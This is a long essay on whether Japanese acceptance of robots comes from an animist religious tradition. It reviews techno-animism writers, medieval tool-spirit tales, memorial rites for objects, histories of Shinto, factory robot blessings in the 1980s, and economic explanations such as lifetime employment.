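# Does Japanese Robot Culture Reflect an Animist Acceptance of Machines?

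## What the claim says and who first made it

The animism thesis is the claim that Shinto or Buddhist belief in spirits within things makes the Japanese welcome robots. Engineers, journalists and anthropologists have repeated it for about half a century, usually adding that people in the West distrust robots because Christianity taught them to set humans apart from everything else. An often-quoted version comes from Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy, the robot hero of Japanese comics and television. Tezuka said that the Japanese do not separate man from the world about him, so they accept robots as they accept insects and rocks, and that in Japan one finds "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance."

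Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, repeated the remark in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018), an essay for *Wired*. The blog Green Shinto shared the essay in *Robot animism* (2019) as another call to give up a human-centred view of the world. Ito gives no date or source for Tezuka's words and introduces them as a comment on Buddhism, though they mention no religion. They also overstate how calmly Japan accepted robots. In January 1982, *Japan debates robot promise of a 'brave new world'* in The Christian Science Monitor reported that Japanese labour federations were closely examining what automation would do to lifetime employment. Tetsuo Ihara, a Tokyo University professor, wanted a tax on every robot to pay for the insurance and pensions of the workers it replaced.

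Ito bases the Shinto half of his case on a talk by a Japanese professor, whose name he had forgotten, at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s. The professor said that spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and houses, and that Westerners find this idea childish or primitive. He cited the Luddites, who smashed automated looms in the nineteenth century, as an example of where the Western attitude leads. He then showed a picture of a Japanese factory robot with a cap and a name, whose workmates treated it as a colleague. Ito adds, wrongly, that Shinto is still Japan's official religion, though the 1947 constitution bars the state from religious activity. He also wonders whether slavery, rather than religion, explains some of the difference. Western societies ran slavery on an industrial scale and Japan did not, so the masters' old fear of revolt may have passed on to robots.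 If he is right, religion explains less of the difference between Western and Japanese attitudes to robots.

Shinto, the native religious tradition of Japan, centres much more on shrines, festivals and rites than on creed. Toji Kamata, a scholar of religion at Kyoto University, calls it a religion of "awe, shrine groves, community, arts, and entertainment." Its worshippers honour kami, deities or sacred forces that may reside in the sun, a mountain or an old tree. Buddhism reached Japan from the Asian mainland in the sixth century, and its temples handle most funerals and memorial rites. Many Japanese Buddhists hold that plants, and even rocks and rivers, have Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. Most families use both shrines and temples. Scholars use the word "animism" to mean attributing spirit, life or mind to things that are not living; it is not the name of any Japanese faith.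 Techno-animism is the same habit applied to machines and manufactured goods.

### Three claims in one

Makoto Kureha, a critic of the thesis, gives the clearest analysis of it in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots", 2021). Kureha divides it into an observation, an explanation and an evaluation. The observation is that the Japanese treat artefacts in an animist and friendly way and Westerners do not. The explanation is that this difference comes from older views of nature and animals, especially religious ones. The evaluation is that the Japanese view of artefacts suits the coming society better than the Western view does.

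Someone could accept the observation but attribute it to comic books rather than animism. Even a person who accepts the animist explanation could think the attitude is a bad one for people who are about to share their homes with talking machines. The explanation does depend on the observation, though, so it fails if the observation is false.

People who make the claim usually combine its parts. Kureha, a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, quotes a 2018 book by the roboticist Shuro Nakajima, who admits that the point may already have been made too often. Nakajima writes that most Japanese see robots as companions. He says they thank the gods of mountains, rivers and trees, while the West has only one God, which makes it hard for Westerners to accept the creation of anything greater than man. He concludes that robots can find a general market in Japan. Within a few lines he describes an attitude,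 explains its cause and makes a commercial forecast, but he offers no evidence for any of them. Another roboticist, Minoru Asada, wrote in 2010 that the Japanese sense a soul even in desks and cups, and so find it fairly easy to think that a robot has a heart.

Kureha also complains that proponents of the thesis leave its main words vague. They do not say whether "the Japanese" include the people of Hokkaido and Okinawa, whose cultures developed separately, or foreigners living in Japan. "Soul" is even vaguer, because it can mean life, mind or divinity, and different authors use it in different senses. Believing that a telephone contains a god is different from believing that it contains a mind, and a researcher who asked about one belief could easily miss the other.

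### Seeing a spirit and liking the machine

Kureha's most useful distinction is between an animist attitude and a friendly one. An animist attitude is the judgement that a thing has a spirit, life or mind, while a friendly attitude is liking, trusting or wanting the thing. People who hold the thesis often treat the two as going together without giving a reason.

People can treat a thing as alive without being friendly to it. Kureha gives the example of someone who loses patience with a television that has a bad picture and hits it, as if the set were alive and could be taught a lesson. Kureha's other example comes from work by the robotics researchers Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues on why children abuse robots. The children abused the robot even though they regarded it as humanlike and more than a machine. Some were curious, some enjoyed it, and some did it because other people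 told them to. Medieval Japanese tales also describe tsukumogami, tools that acquire a spirit with age and may turn on people.

People can just as easily be friendly toward robots without being animists. A welder may be glad of a robot because it takes over a filthy job. *Ask a robot to show you around Japan's Expo '85*, a Christian Science Monitor report on Japanese robots in the 1980s, describes something similar at a Mazda car plant, where most workers were happy to be free of dirty and dangerous work. They sometimes regarded the robots as friendly rivals and in some cases gave them affectionate nicknames. The nicknames show fondness, but they are much weaker evidence of a belief in spirits, since people also name boats and hurricanes.

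So a survey finding that Japanese respondents believe objects can have souls would support half of the observation, but it wouldn't show whether the same people want a robot in the house.

### From a design congress to the robot laboratory

The earliest statement of the thesis that Kureha could find is a keynote lecture the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at a world congress of industrial designers in Kyoto in 1973. He explained to this international audience what was special about Japanese things. The design magazine *Industrial Art News* (*工芸ニュース*) printed a summary the next year, *人の心と物の世界* (1974), with the English title "Soul and material things."

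Umesao began by declaring that animism, which scholars had taken for a primitive form of religion, was still alive in Japan. He said that as construction and the growth of cities destroyed the plants, insects and fish in which the gods had lived, the gods had moved into everything in the city, including its buildings, machines and tools. As proof, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw decorations on cars and bicycles and setting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

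The customs were real, but they are weak evidence that people believed a god lived in the telephone. A driver who hangs straw on the bumper may just be asking a god who lives elsewhere for protection on the road. None of these examples involves a robot, either.

In 1983 Takuji Okuno, also an anthropologist, named the idea in an essay whose title means roughly "An Introduction to Techno-Animism". This is the earliest use of the term that Kureha has traced, though Kureha could not establish whether Okuno took the idea from Umesao. An English-language guidebook that Umesao edited in 1985 spread the term abroad. The American anthropologist Anne Allison made it so widely known in 2006 that some people credit her with inventing it, an error that Kureha (2022) corrects in slides also titled *日本人とロボット*.

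Okuno moved the emphasis from gods to life and mind. In a 2002 book, he wrote that people in East Asia used to talk with the animals and plants around them. Now that electronic machines fill their surroundings, young people there relate just as easily to cars, mobile phones, computers and robots. He argued that the Japanese see living creatures in machines because they have lost the nature that once surrounded them. Western Europeans, in his view, placed humans above both animals and machines under the influence of Christianity.

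Okuno also made the strongest claims for the value of techno-animism. He called it the sensibility that would open up the twenty-first century, the century of the information revolution. He thought it would help with terrorism, war, environmental destruction, the excessive pursuit of efficiency and the control of individuals, all of which he traced to an estrangement between humans and machines. Kureha finds this much too simple. That objection seems right, since growing fond of a weapon, or treating it like an animal, would probably not prevent a war.

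Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science, had a different account of how a machine comes to have a spirit. In *The Culture of Anima* (1985), he argued that because everything in the natural environment has a soul, a tool made from natural materials must have one too. Naho Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006) quotes the next step of the argument, that a tool's soul comes alive when the tool first works alongside a person, and that people often name their tools because they are "companions of man in life and work". Yoshida's modern example was the factory worker who names a robot. The Mazda Motor Corporation, which had about 385 robots welding and painting its cars, published the book. Mazda's obvious interest in this account doesn't make Yoshida wrong, but evidence from another source would be useful.

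Kitano, then at Waseda University in Tokyo, assumed that the Japanese welcome robots and tried to explain why. She starts with the Shinto belief that the sun, the moon, mountains and trees have spirits, a belief she says later extended to everyday utensils. She argues that it survives in things people do without discussing them. They take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine to be burned, and at New Year some take their cars to a shrine to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the success of the industry.

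Kitano adds the idea of *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she reads literally as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony among people. In this tradition, a person's identity depends on their place in a web of relationships. A tool similarly gets its identity from its owner, and in earlier centuries many tools were marked with the owner's name and the date of first use. A robot that stays close to its owner and serves for years can therefore come to have a spirit, and so gain a place in this order. An owner who treats the robot properly can expect proper behaviour in return. Kitano concludes that intelligent robots "may be easily accepted socially because of the belief in its spirit."

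Kitano was right to write "may", because she reports no survey, no comparison with another country and no case of a person who accepted a robot because of its spirit. The visit to Munakata Taisha shows only that a company prayed for a product. Later users of the thesis tend to omit her warning that the spirit she describes is tied to the owner and should not be confused with the independent mind of a robot in Western science fiction. If she is right about the spirit, even someone who firmly believes that tools have spirits might not think that a robot has thoughts of its own.

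### Shinto or Buddhism, Japan or East Asia

All of these authors agree that Western Europeans and Americans lack the attitude, but they disagree about where it comes from and who has it. Yoshida and Kitano trace it to Shinto. Kitano contrasts Japan with the West, though she says that neither is a uniform culture and that she uses "the West" as a mirror. Okuno traces the attitude to Buddhism and contrasts East Asia with Western Europe. Umesao spoke of gods in things. Ito draws on both religions without choosing between them.

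The roboticist Masahiro Mori gives the most literal Buddhist version of the claim. Frederik Schodt, who first interviewed Mori in 1986, recalls in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* (2020) that Mori's work on robots had led him to Buddhism and its teaching that Buddha-nature is in all things, sentient or not. In a text carried by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Mori argues that since the Buddha said "all things", which includes rocks, rivers, dogs and bacteria, machines and robots must have Buddha-nature too. This is quite different from believing that a spirit lives in a particular tool. If Buddha-nature is in everything, a robot has it no more than the workbench underneath does, so people who accept the teaching have no special reason to warm to the robot.

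A researcher could test these versions against each other. Shinto has few followers outside Japan, so if it is the source, the attitude should be mostly limited to Japan. If the source is the Buddhism that Japan shares with its neighbours, Koreans and Taiwanese should show the attitude too. A survey of only Japanese and Americans could not show which religion is the source.

### What each part would need

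To test the observation, researchers would have to ask the same questions of comparable groups in Japan and several other countries, separating whether people think a robot has a spirit, life or mind from whether they like it or want it. They would also have to distinguish reflexes from judgements. People in general see geometric shapes as alive when they move in certain ways on a screen, but, as Kureha points out, nobody tries to feed the shapes. Such a reaction, in Japan or anywhere else, is not in itself a belief about spirits.

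A difference between Japan and the United States is not enough to support the explanation, because the two countries differ in many ways besides religion. If the explanation is right, people in Japan who hold animist beliefs more strongly should be friendlier to robots than those who do not. There should also be evidence that the tradition is as old as its advocates suppose and that it covered manufactured things. Other possible causes need to be considered too. When MIT Technology Review asked in 1999 why Japan was putting so much effort into humanoid robots, Japanese researchers said that Tezuka's cartoon had inspired them. Kureha cites the robotics writer Nakayama, who gives lifetime employment as one reason why the Japanese did not fear losing their jobs to factory robots in the 1980s.

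The evaluation requires evidence about consequences, and then a decision about which ones matter. Kureha considers two possible benefits, that robots would be easier to introduce into workplaces and homes and that people would be less violent toward them, and finds neither well established. He weighs these against the risk that a manufacturer will exploit a customer's attachment, for instance by announcing that the robot has needs and charging for them. Settling this would take more than a count of believers. Researchers would have to follow people who treat a robot as a living companion and people who treat it as an appliance, see how each group fares over some years, and then argue about which is better off.

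## Whether Japan has an old animist tradition that covers machines

The animism thesis is that the Japanese take to robots today because their religion taught them long ago that things have spirits. Its best evidence is medieval tales about tools that come alive, a Buddhist doctrine about plants, memorial rites for needles and dolls, and the straw decorations that drivers hang on their cars at New Year. All of this evidence is genuine, but it shows less agreement about what an object is, and less fondness for objects, than the thesis requires.

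### Tools that take revenge

The most cited source on tsukumogami is the *Tsukumogami ki*, an illustrated tale from the Muromachi period (1336–1573). A courtier noted in his diary that he saw a set of tsukumogami scrolls at the Imperial Palace in 1485. In the version that Noriko Reider (2009) translates in *Tsukumogami ki 付喪神記 (The Record of Tool Specters)*, tools receive souls after a hundred years and start to trick people, so households throw out their old things at the year-end cleaning, before the tools reach that age. One winter the discarded tools meet to complain that, after serving faithfully, they now lie in the alleys for oxen and horses to kick. When a rosary advises them to return hostility with benevolence, a club beats it nearly to death. On the lunar New Year's Eve a creation god turns the tools into specters. They settle near the capital to be close to the people and animals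 they eat, and they hold banquets and write poetry until Buddhist guardian spirits overpower them. Then they repent, take vows under the rosary and become Buddhas.

In this tale a tool can become a person with a grievance, but an ordinary tool is not yet a person. The specters worry that if they neglect their god they will be like "nonsentient beings like trees and rocks", which fits poorly with the idea that trees and rocks in Japan already have spirits. The human characters are afraid, and the practical advice is to get rid of a tool while it is still harmless.

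In *Animating Objects* (2009), Reider argues that the tale's author mainly wanted to spread the doctrines of Shingon, an esoteric school of Buddhism, and used an existing belief in tool specters to do it. The story implies that if even vengeful tools can attain Buddhahood through Shingon, its readers certainly can. It is also full of puns and parodies of court literature, so it is not a reliable record of what ordinary people thought.

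There was some earlier belief in object spirits, however. A collection of stories from about 1120 includes a copper decanter whose spirit appears as a man three feet tall, and an oil pot that kills a sick girl. The storyteller blames the death on an evil spirit that had possessed the pot, rather than on a soul of the pot's own. The *Tsukumogami ki* mentions rival Buddhists who also explained tool specters as possession and asked how inanimate objects could have souls. Medieval writers therefore disagreed about whether objects could have souls, an idea that the thesis treats as common sense in Japan.

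Later, in the comic books of the eighteenth century, many tool specters are friendly little helpers to humans. They look more like the robots of modern fiction than the man-eaters do, but Adam Kabat, a scholar whom Reider cites, doubts whether they should count as tsukumogami at all.

The best-known advocates of techno-animism made surprisingly little use of this material. Kureha points out that Umesao and Okuno both presented the spirit in manufactured things as a modern development. Kureha guesses that they missed the older tales because they were intent on deriving this spirit from Japanese harmony with nature.

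### Buddhahood for plants and pots

The Buddhist doctrine of *sōmoku jōbutsu* holds that grasses and trees can attain Buddhahood. *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects* (Angelika Kretschmer, 2000) notes that Indian Buddhists do not seem to have credited plants with this ability. Some Chinese thinkers took the idea seriously, and it flourished in Japan, where Kūkai (774–835), the founder of Shingon, was the first to mention it. Fabio Rambelli, a scholar of Japanese religion quoted by Reider, says that "plants" in most premodern treatises meant everything nonsentient, including human artefacts. The doctrine therefore covers a cooking pot and, by extension, a robot. It is the best support there is for an old Japanese teaching that includes manufactured goods.

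The doctrine offers very little guidance on how to treat the pot, however. Jacqueline Stone, another historian whom Reider quotes, traces it to debates about how far the claim of universal Buddhahood extended, rather than to any response to nature. In the early ninth century, the monk Saichō was still arguing that every person could become a Buddha, which his contemporary Tokuitsu denied. A monk could defend the Buddhahood of pots without feeling affection, fear or gratitude toward them. Reider also thinks most people outside the monasteries would not have known the doctrine, and would have accepted it more readily for mountains than for kitchenware.

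Kretschmer considers whether the doctrine inspired the memorial rites for objects and finds the case weak. If it had, there should be traces of such rites from the centuries when monks discussed it most, but there is no proof of any. People who attend the rites today do not give it as their reason. Rites for plants are also extremely rare in Japan, while rites for made objects are common, the reverse of what one would expect from a doctrine about grasses and trees.

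### Thanking the needles

The word kuyō translates a Sanskrit term for bringing offerings. Buddhists first used it for worship of the Buddha, his teaching and the monastic community, and the Japanese now use it mainly for rites for ancestors. Kretschmer's list of kuyō includes rites for chopsticks, combs, clocks, personal seals and semiconductors. Scholars generally date the first rites for objects to the Edo period (1603–1868), beginning with needles and writing brushes. Trade associations started many of the others much later. Opticians, framemakers and lensmakers set up a memorial stone for eyeglasses in Tokyo's Ueno Park in 1968 and hold a ceremony there every spring.

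The needle rite is older but has changed a great deal. People used to stick their worn-out needles into tofu at home or at work, then float them down a river or take them to a temple. Senso-ji, a large temple in Tokyo, had stone boxes where anyone could leave a needle on any day of the year. The custom peaked around 1890 and then declined. In the twentieth century, the tailoring trade revived it as a public ceremony on a fixed date.

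Kretschmer attended the needle rite at Senso-ji on 8 February 1996. Women pushed needles into large blocks of tofu, burned incense and bowed. A priest explained that the needles had worked hard all their lives and now had something soft to pierce. He told her afterwards that the temple would bury them, adding in English that this was "reincarnation" and had nothing to do with recycling. Nearly everyone she asked had come to thank the needles. Some also wanted to sew better or avoid injury, and a tattooist had brought the needles from his work. Only one old woman said that needles were frightening. Many of the needles looked undamaged to Kretschmer, so people were evidently holding the rite for tools that had not yet worn out.

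Rites for objects are the most favorable evidence in the collection for an animist tradition, but Kretschmer warns against reading them too sentimentally. The gratitude, she writes, "can arise from a sense of duty as much as from sentimental attachment", and she gives more weight to the wish for safety, skill and success at work. She also suggests that people hold these rites because of the human effort put into the objects. The painter Tanomura Chikuden (1777–1835), who set up a memorial stone for his brushes, thought of them as an extension of his own body. If she is right, a needle gets its status from the person who sewed with it, so a new robot would have no such status, though it might gain it after ten years in someone's home.

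With dolls, though, people do seem to suspect that something lives in the object, and they want it out of the house. The Awashima Kada Shrine in Wakayama receives about 300,000 dolls a year. In 1999 its chief priest told a newspaper that people come to dispose of dolls that might bring evil upon them, and that it seemed very cruel to treat the dolls as mere garbage. When the shrine learned that burning vinyl dolls released dioxin, it decided to purify them and, if the owners agreed, give them to children's charities. Presumably nobody would give a child a doll that was still dangerous, so the rite must be able to settle whatever was in it.

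Memorial rites also help people part with their possessions. Allegra Lab's *Heritage out of Control* describes them as a way to show respect for objects while removing waste from people's lives, and connects them with *mottainai*, the guilt or sadness of throwing away something that still has some use. Temples later adapted this kind of rite for robot dogs. A person could want such a rite for a broken machine out of guilt, without thinking that the machine had a soul.

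The New Year straw on cars is the weakest evidence of how people regard the object itself. It may be part of a welcome for a visiting god, since Reider explains that the year-end cleaning was partly a preparation for the god of the coming year. The driver probably feels more prudence than affection, much like a seamstress who prays not to prick her finger.

### How old is Shinto?

Proponents of the thesis usually attribute these attitudes to Shinto, which they treat as Japan's native religion since prehistory. Toshio Kuroda (1926–1993), a historian of medieval Japan, disputed this view of Shinto for much of his career. Dobbins (1996), in *Kuroda Toshio and His Scholarship*, describes his theories as revolutionary and controversial. Kuroda argued that Shinto became an independent religion only in modern times. For earlier centuries he called it a "ghost image", produced by a word that linked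 unrelated things. In *The Discourse on the "Land of Kami" (Shinkoku) in Medieval Japan* (1996), he described even medieval Shinto doctrines as a construct of Buddhism. The sharp division that people now take for granted owes much to the government, which ordered Shinto separated from Buddhism in 1868.

Mark Teeuwen's *From Jindo to Shinto* (2002) traces the word *Shinto* through the early sources. It appears only four times in the *Nihon shoki*, the court chronicle of 720, in passages about how Buddhism became established in Japan. Teeuwen concludes that a Buddhist monk introduced it as a term for the shrines and their kami. One passage says that the emperor Kōtoku "made light of" them, for example by cutting down the trees of a shrine. In a temple document of 788, a kami speaks through a possessed person and complains that its condition is a punishment for evil deeds in past ages, which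 is hard to reconcile with a proud and separate native faith.

Teeuwen's conclusion is milder than Kuroda's and seems the better guide here. Kami and their shrines were real and concrete, and people worshipped there throughout, but Shinto as a single concept began to take shape only in the Middle Ages. The historians' case is therefore compatible with widespread belief in spirits in ancient Japan, but not with the claim that a doctrine came down intact from prehistory and was extended from trees to needles and then to robots.

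### The appeal to prehistory

The image of Shinto as a gentle religion of nature, in which all beings are equal, is more recent still. In *Robot Companions*, Fabio Gygi traces it to a group that the scholar of religion Susumu Shimazono named the "spiritual intellectuals" in 1993. These folklorists, anthropologists, scholars of religion and public writers, active from the 1970s to the 1990s, connected Japanese identity to a supposed original religion centred on animism. Many progressive thinkers disliked Shinto because of its part in wartime emperor worship, so the idea of a Shinto thousands of years older than the modern state was attractive.

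Takeshi Umehara traced the tradition back the furthest, claiming that "ancient Shinto" began in the Jōmon period, which Gygi dates from 12,000 to 250 BC. He described it as a belief in the spirit of trees, in vitality and in the equality of all beings. The people of that time left pottery and figurines but no writing, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish what they thought about equality. Nothing in Umehara's description concerns tools.

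Inken Prohl examined the work of these intellectuals in *Prophets of salvation coming out of the forests of Japan* (2002). She finds it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system one could "accurately and usefully" call animistic, because religion in Japan has changed so often and differed so much between regions. Her objection is to a single system covering the whole country, so it doesn't exclude local cults of a tree or a rock. An advocate could fairly reply that animism is rarely a system anyway, but would then have to show which local cults grew into a national attitude to machines. Umehara appealed to the Jōmon period instead of showing this. Gygi also cites a study of the earliest local records which suggests that people's relationship with their gods was violent at first, and that they had to pacify the gods before they could live alongside them.

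### Was there harmony with nature to transfer?

Okuno's version of the thesis also depends on an old friendship with plants and animals, which several critics cited by Kureha think never existed. The philosopher Masahiro Morioka gave the name "eco-nationalism" to the belief that spreading the culture and values of one's own people will solve environmental problems. He objected that the contrast between a technological West and a natural East is crude, and that European and American environmental thinkers have urged coexistence with nature for two hundred years.

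The history of Japan's forests is similar. Conrad Totman describes two periods of heavy felling before industrialisation, one in antiquity and a worse one in early modern times. The woods survived the second because the shogunate and the villages limited cutting and planted trees, for practical reasons rather than out of love of nature. The historian Katsutaka Hōjō says that treeless landscapes were widespread until modern times, and that people forgot them after the mass planting of cedars following the Second World War. In a 2015 comparison of what people of different nationalities associate with nature, Koreans stood out for seeing it as a partner to live with, while the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery.

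These findings bear more on whether people were friendly to nature than on whether they believed it had spirits. A person can cut down a tree and still think a spirit lives in it, and may be more nervous for having done so. Ikuo Nakamura argues that people created memorial rites for whales out of awe and fear of the animals they killed, although admirers of Japanese animism cite the rites as a sign of kindness to animals. If he is right, the whalers were animists, but their animism did not make them want to live in harmony with whales. The same attitude toward machines probably would not lead people to welcome them.

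### Whether a reworked tradition can still matter

An advocate could accept nearly all of this and still rightly reply that a tradition does not have to be ancient to affect behaviour. A seamstress who goes to Senso-ji every February because a trade association revived the custom is still thanking her needles. Teeuwen similarly argues that Shinto began as a theologians' concept and went on to have a real historical impact. Japanese children can also pick up the idea of a spirit in a machine from popular culture, which Kretschmer says includes ghost stories about vending machines and mobile phones. She quotes Atsuo Takanishi, a professor of mechanical engineering, who told Time in 2000 that his grandmother believed even a small stone on the road had a soul, and that it was no big leap to believe the same of a machine. Kretschmer suspects some exaggeration, meant to make the Japanese seem uniquely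 sensitive, but the grandmother may well have believed it.

Gygi offers a more careful version of the reply. He thinks Japan has inherited a set of techniques for making particular things seem alive. For example, a priest performs an "eye-opening" ceremony on a new statue, and worshippers then treat it as a real presence of the Buddha, but they do not expect it to move. According to one story, a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down in 1082 and joined the monk Eikan as he walked around its altar. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and the statue looked back over its shoulder and told him that he was slow. The story depends on everyone knowing that statues don't move. Gygi's account could explain, without assuming any ancient belief about machines, why a robot sometimes seems alive to its owner. However, it leaves little contrast with the West, since he finds something similar in the motorist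 who takes a breakdown for an act of malice.

The historical evidence rules out, about as firmly as historical evidence can, an unbroken ancient religion that taught the Japanese to regard manufactured things as friends. It cannot show what people in Japan believe now, which is a question for surveys, or whether a recently learned belief makes them kinder to robots. It does make the direction of cause harder to establish, because writers, trade associations and professors reworked the tradition in the same decades that engineers were building the robots, and people who already liked robots had good reason to find animism an appealing explanation. To show that the tradition made people more accepting of robots, researchers would have to find people who learned the rites or the tales first and warmed to machines afterwards.

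## Factory robots blessed by Shinto priests in the 1980s

The earliest modern robots cited for the animism thesis are factory arms that welded, painted and loaded parts. Japanese manufacturers bought them in large numbers from the late 1970s, and foreign visitors told stories of priests blessing them and workers naming them. The best-known account is Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988), which he began researching in the mid-1980s, when many of the people involved were still working.

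### What visitors saw

Schodt recounts a story from Joseph Engelberger, the American businessman whose company made the first industrial robot, the Unimate. At a rural factory with thirty-two employees, Engelberger watched a ceremony to consecrate two new Unimates that Kawasaki had built in Japan. The employees had put on clean, crisp suits. A Shinto altar with fruit, vegetables and fish stood in front of the robots, and flowers hung around the machines. Two priests chanted, banged sticks, and blessed the robots, the general manager and Engelberger. The manager then asked the staff to welcome their "new fellow workers", the robots started up, and everybody clapped.

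The priests blessed two businessmen in the same ceremony, so the blessing can't have been a statement about what sort of being a robot is. Like the New Year straw on cars, it may have been only a request for protection. The manager's words are better evidence for the thesis, because the manager treated the robots as colleagues, at least during the speech. But this is one ceremony, as remembered by a man who sold robots for a living. His story is quite believable, though it doesn't show what the thirty-two employees were thinking when they clapped.

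Naming robots seems to have started with the workers. Schodt writes that at Nissan's Zama plant and the early plants of the robot maker Fanuc, employees often took the initiative and named robots after popular singers, actors and cartoon characters. Some also decorated them with photographs or drawings. Other Japanese factories, and later some Western ones, copied the idea to soften the look of the shop floor. Since the habit also spread to the West, it doesn't depend on Shinto.

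In some retellings, workers also wished their robots good morning. Even if this was common, it would be weak evidence of animism, because set phrases were a routine part of mornings in Japanese factories. In one plant of the period, workers in each department looked up at a notice on the wall and recited a chant in praise of safety.

The visitors were also seeing showcase factories, and their stories became exaggerated in the retelling. The journalist Henry Scott-Stokes quoted a Tokyo psychologist, Seiichiro Akiyama, who said of robots, "We want to stroke them." The quote spread through the Western press, where some writers were then describing the Japanese themselves as robot-like. Schodt thought that people trying to explain Japan's early start had built outrageous claims on a mild example of animism. Industrial robots are dangerous, and he saw no more sign of Japanese workers hugging them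 than of Americans kissing a hot car radiator. Gensuke Okada, who helped bring Kawasaki into the robot business, told him that neither sentiment nor religion had motivated the company in the early 1970s. Okada said Japanese industry was "very pragmatic" and wanted to do the work faster and better.

Schodt did think that animism lies closer to the surface in Japan than elsewhere, and readers seem to have remembered this. A review of *Inside the Robot Kingdom* credits him with describing a "culturally conditioned" acceptance of robots in Japanese industry. The paperback's cover advertises an explanation of "Japan's love of robots", which assumes much of what he questions in his chapter on the factories.

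Kawasaki officials told Schodt that the blessings had once been common but had become rare. The company supplied robots to many factories and so was in a good position to know, but the officials were giving their impression rather than a count.

### A rite for anything new

Japanese factories held ceremonies for many things besides robots. Lewis (1986), in *Religious Rites in a Japanese Factory*, described the rites at a large synthetic-fibre plant in the Kansai region, based on fieldwork there between 1981 and 1984. Mechanisation had helped to cut the plant's workforce from about 10,000 to about 4,000, so its managers were used to new machinery. Whenever the company installed new equipment or put up a building, it held a *jichinsai*, a ground-breaking ceremony to appease the local deity. It also bought safety charms for all its vehicles every year and kept protective charms in its buildings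 and most of its offices.

In a *jichinsai*, the company makes peace with the god of the site, who was there before the equipment arrived. Nothing in the rite implies that the equipment has a spirit of its own. Engelberger's ceremony looks like a warmer version of the same rite, with the robots treated like any other new equipment, such as a boiler.

The spirits that people at Lewis's factory took into account were gods of places and ghosts of the dead. After a large fire in 1973, the company began holding Buddhist services for warriors who had died there in a battle in 672, because someone had blamed the fire on neglect of their spirits. Senior managers also visited the Kyoto grave of an Italian engineer who had killed himself in the factory in 1927 and left no children to perform his rites. When the film department had too many accidents, its managers went to the company shrine each month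 to pray for safety. One day they came back to find that one of their men had cut off a finger on a machine. Lewis does not report that anyone suspected a spirit in the machine, even after this accident. The head of the department concluded that the prayers affected people's feelings and had "no technical effect".

Taking part was not a sign of belief, either. Most participants told Lewis they came because it was part of the job, and the plant manager privately denied that the rites did anything. Lewis tabulated eighteen answers: six that the rites had no effect, six that the gods do protect people, and six that any effect was only on the spirit or the feelings.

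Ordinary workers mostly stayed away from the rites and often did not know they existed, in which case the rites can't have made them fonder of the machinery. Lewis surveyed 253 households on the company's housing estate, and only 39 answered his question about religious rites at work, including three of the 31 blue-collar households. They mentioned the ceremony for new plant and buildings most often, but only twelve times.

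Lewis studied one company and does not discuss robots. He also warns that this factory may have held more rites than most, because its catering manager was an amateur medium whom other managers consulted. A blessing may have meant more in a workshop of thirty-two people, where everyone attended. Still, his evidence comes from Japan in the period in question, and it shows that a Japanese company could routinely bless new equipment under managers who did not believe in the blessing.

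### When the priests stopped coming

By the time Schodt wrote, the names were disappearing too. The robots in Fanuc's new plants near Mount Fuji had no decorations or names. A young manager there explained, "We have too many to name now."

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whose 2006 paper many later writers on robots and Shinto cite, argues that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto teaches that the world is full of kami, and that robots share in this sanctity, which makes them natural partners for people. But as Gygi points out, Geraci reports a few pages later that factories dropped the consecrations as the number of robots grew. Once the novelty had worn off, he writes, "'animism' disappeared from the workplace."

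Gygi is right to call this a contradiction. If robots are sacred because everything is, the five-hundredth robot on the line is as sacred as the first, even if the workers have run out of names. A defender of Geraci could reply that a rite may mark the arrival of a new kind of machine, and that people can go on believing in its spirit without calling the priest back for each delivery. That fairly describes how such rites work, but a ceremony to mark a new venture isn't evidence of a belief about robots. If the ceremony did express such a belief, the belief seems to have faded within about a decade.

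Factories also kept buying robots after the ceremonies had become rare, so the blessings weren't what kept workers and managers content with the machines in the late 1980s. Geraci's remark about novelty closely matches Schodt's wording, so the two accounts are probably a single piece of evidence.

### Jobs, unions and money

According to Kureha, writers have often cited the Japanese habit of personifying robots, for instance by naming them, as a reason Japanese factories adopted them so quickly and with so little resistance. The main rival explanation is that Japanese workers did not lose their jobs to robots.

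Regular employees of large Japanese companies could expect to stay until they retired. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) says that Japanese companies with robots retrained workers for other jobs, whereas American companies more commonly dismissed them. A welding robot therefore probably meant a transfer for a welder in Japan but could mean unemployment for one in Detroit. The two could feel very differently about the robot even if they had the same beliefs about spirits.

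Japan's labour federations saw automation as a threat to jobs in 1982, so MacDorman and colleagues go too far when they add that it has never been seen as one in Japan. The federations' worry still fits the economic explanation rather well, since it was about whether lifetime employment would survive.

The structure of Japanese unions probably helped, since most of them organise the employees of a single company, whatever their trade. When a robot replaces a welder, a welders' union loses a member, but a company union keeps that member if the welder moves to inspection or maintenance. The company union also benefits if the company sells more cars. Labour was also scarce when Kawasaki began building robots around 1970, especially for the dirty and dangerous work that the Mazda workers were glad to give up.

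The state made robots cheaper. In 1980 robot makers and insurance companies set up a leasing company, with low-cost loans from a government bank, so that smaller firms could rent machines they could not afford to buy. Tax rules let buyers write off part of the price early. These measures help explain why firms acquired robots, but not why workers tolerated them.

Finally, Japan had more work for robots to do. As MacDorman and colleagues note, it kept its manufacturing through the 1970s and 1980s while most other developed economies were moving into services, and its exports depended on cars and electronics, two heavily automated industries.

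Nobody has separated these causes from one another, or from any small part animism may have played. But the employment explanation does predict that resistance to robots should appear among workers without job guarantees and in periods when the guarantees weaken. Kureha concludes that robots introduced in Japan now, after the decline of lifetime employment, could meet resistance even from people who see a spirit in them.

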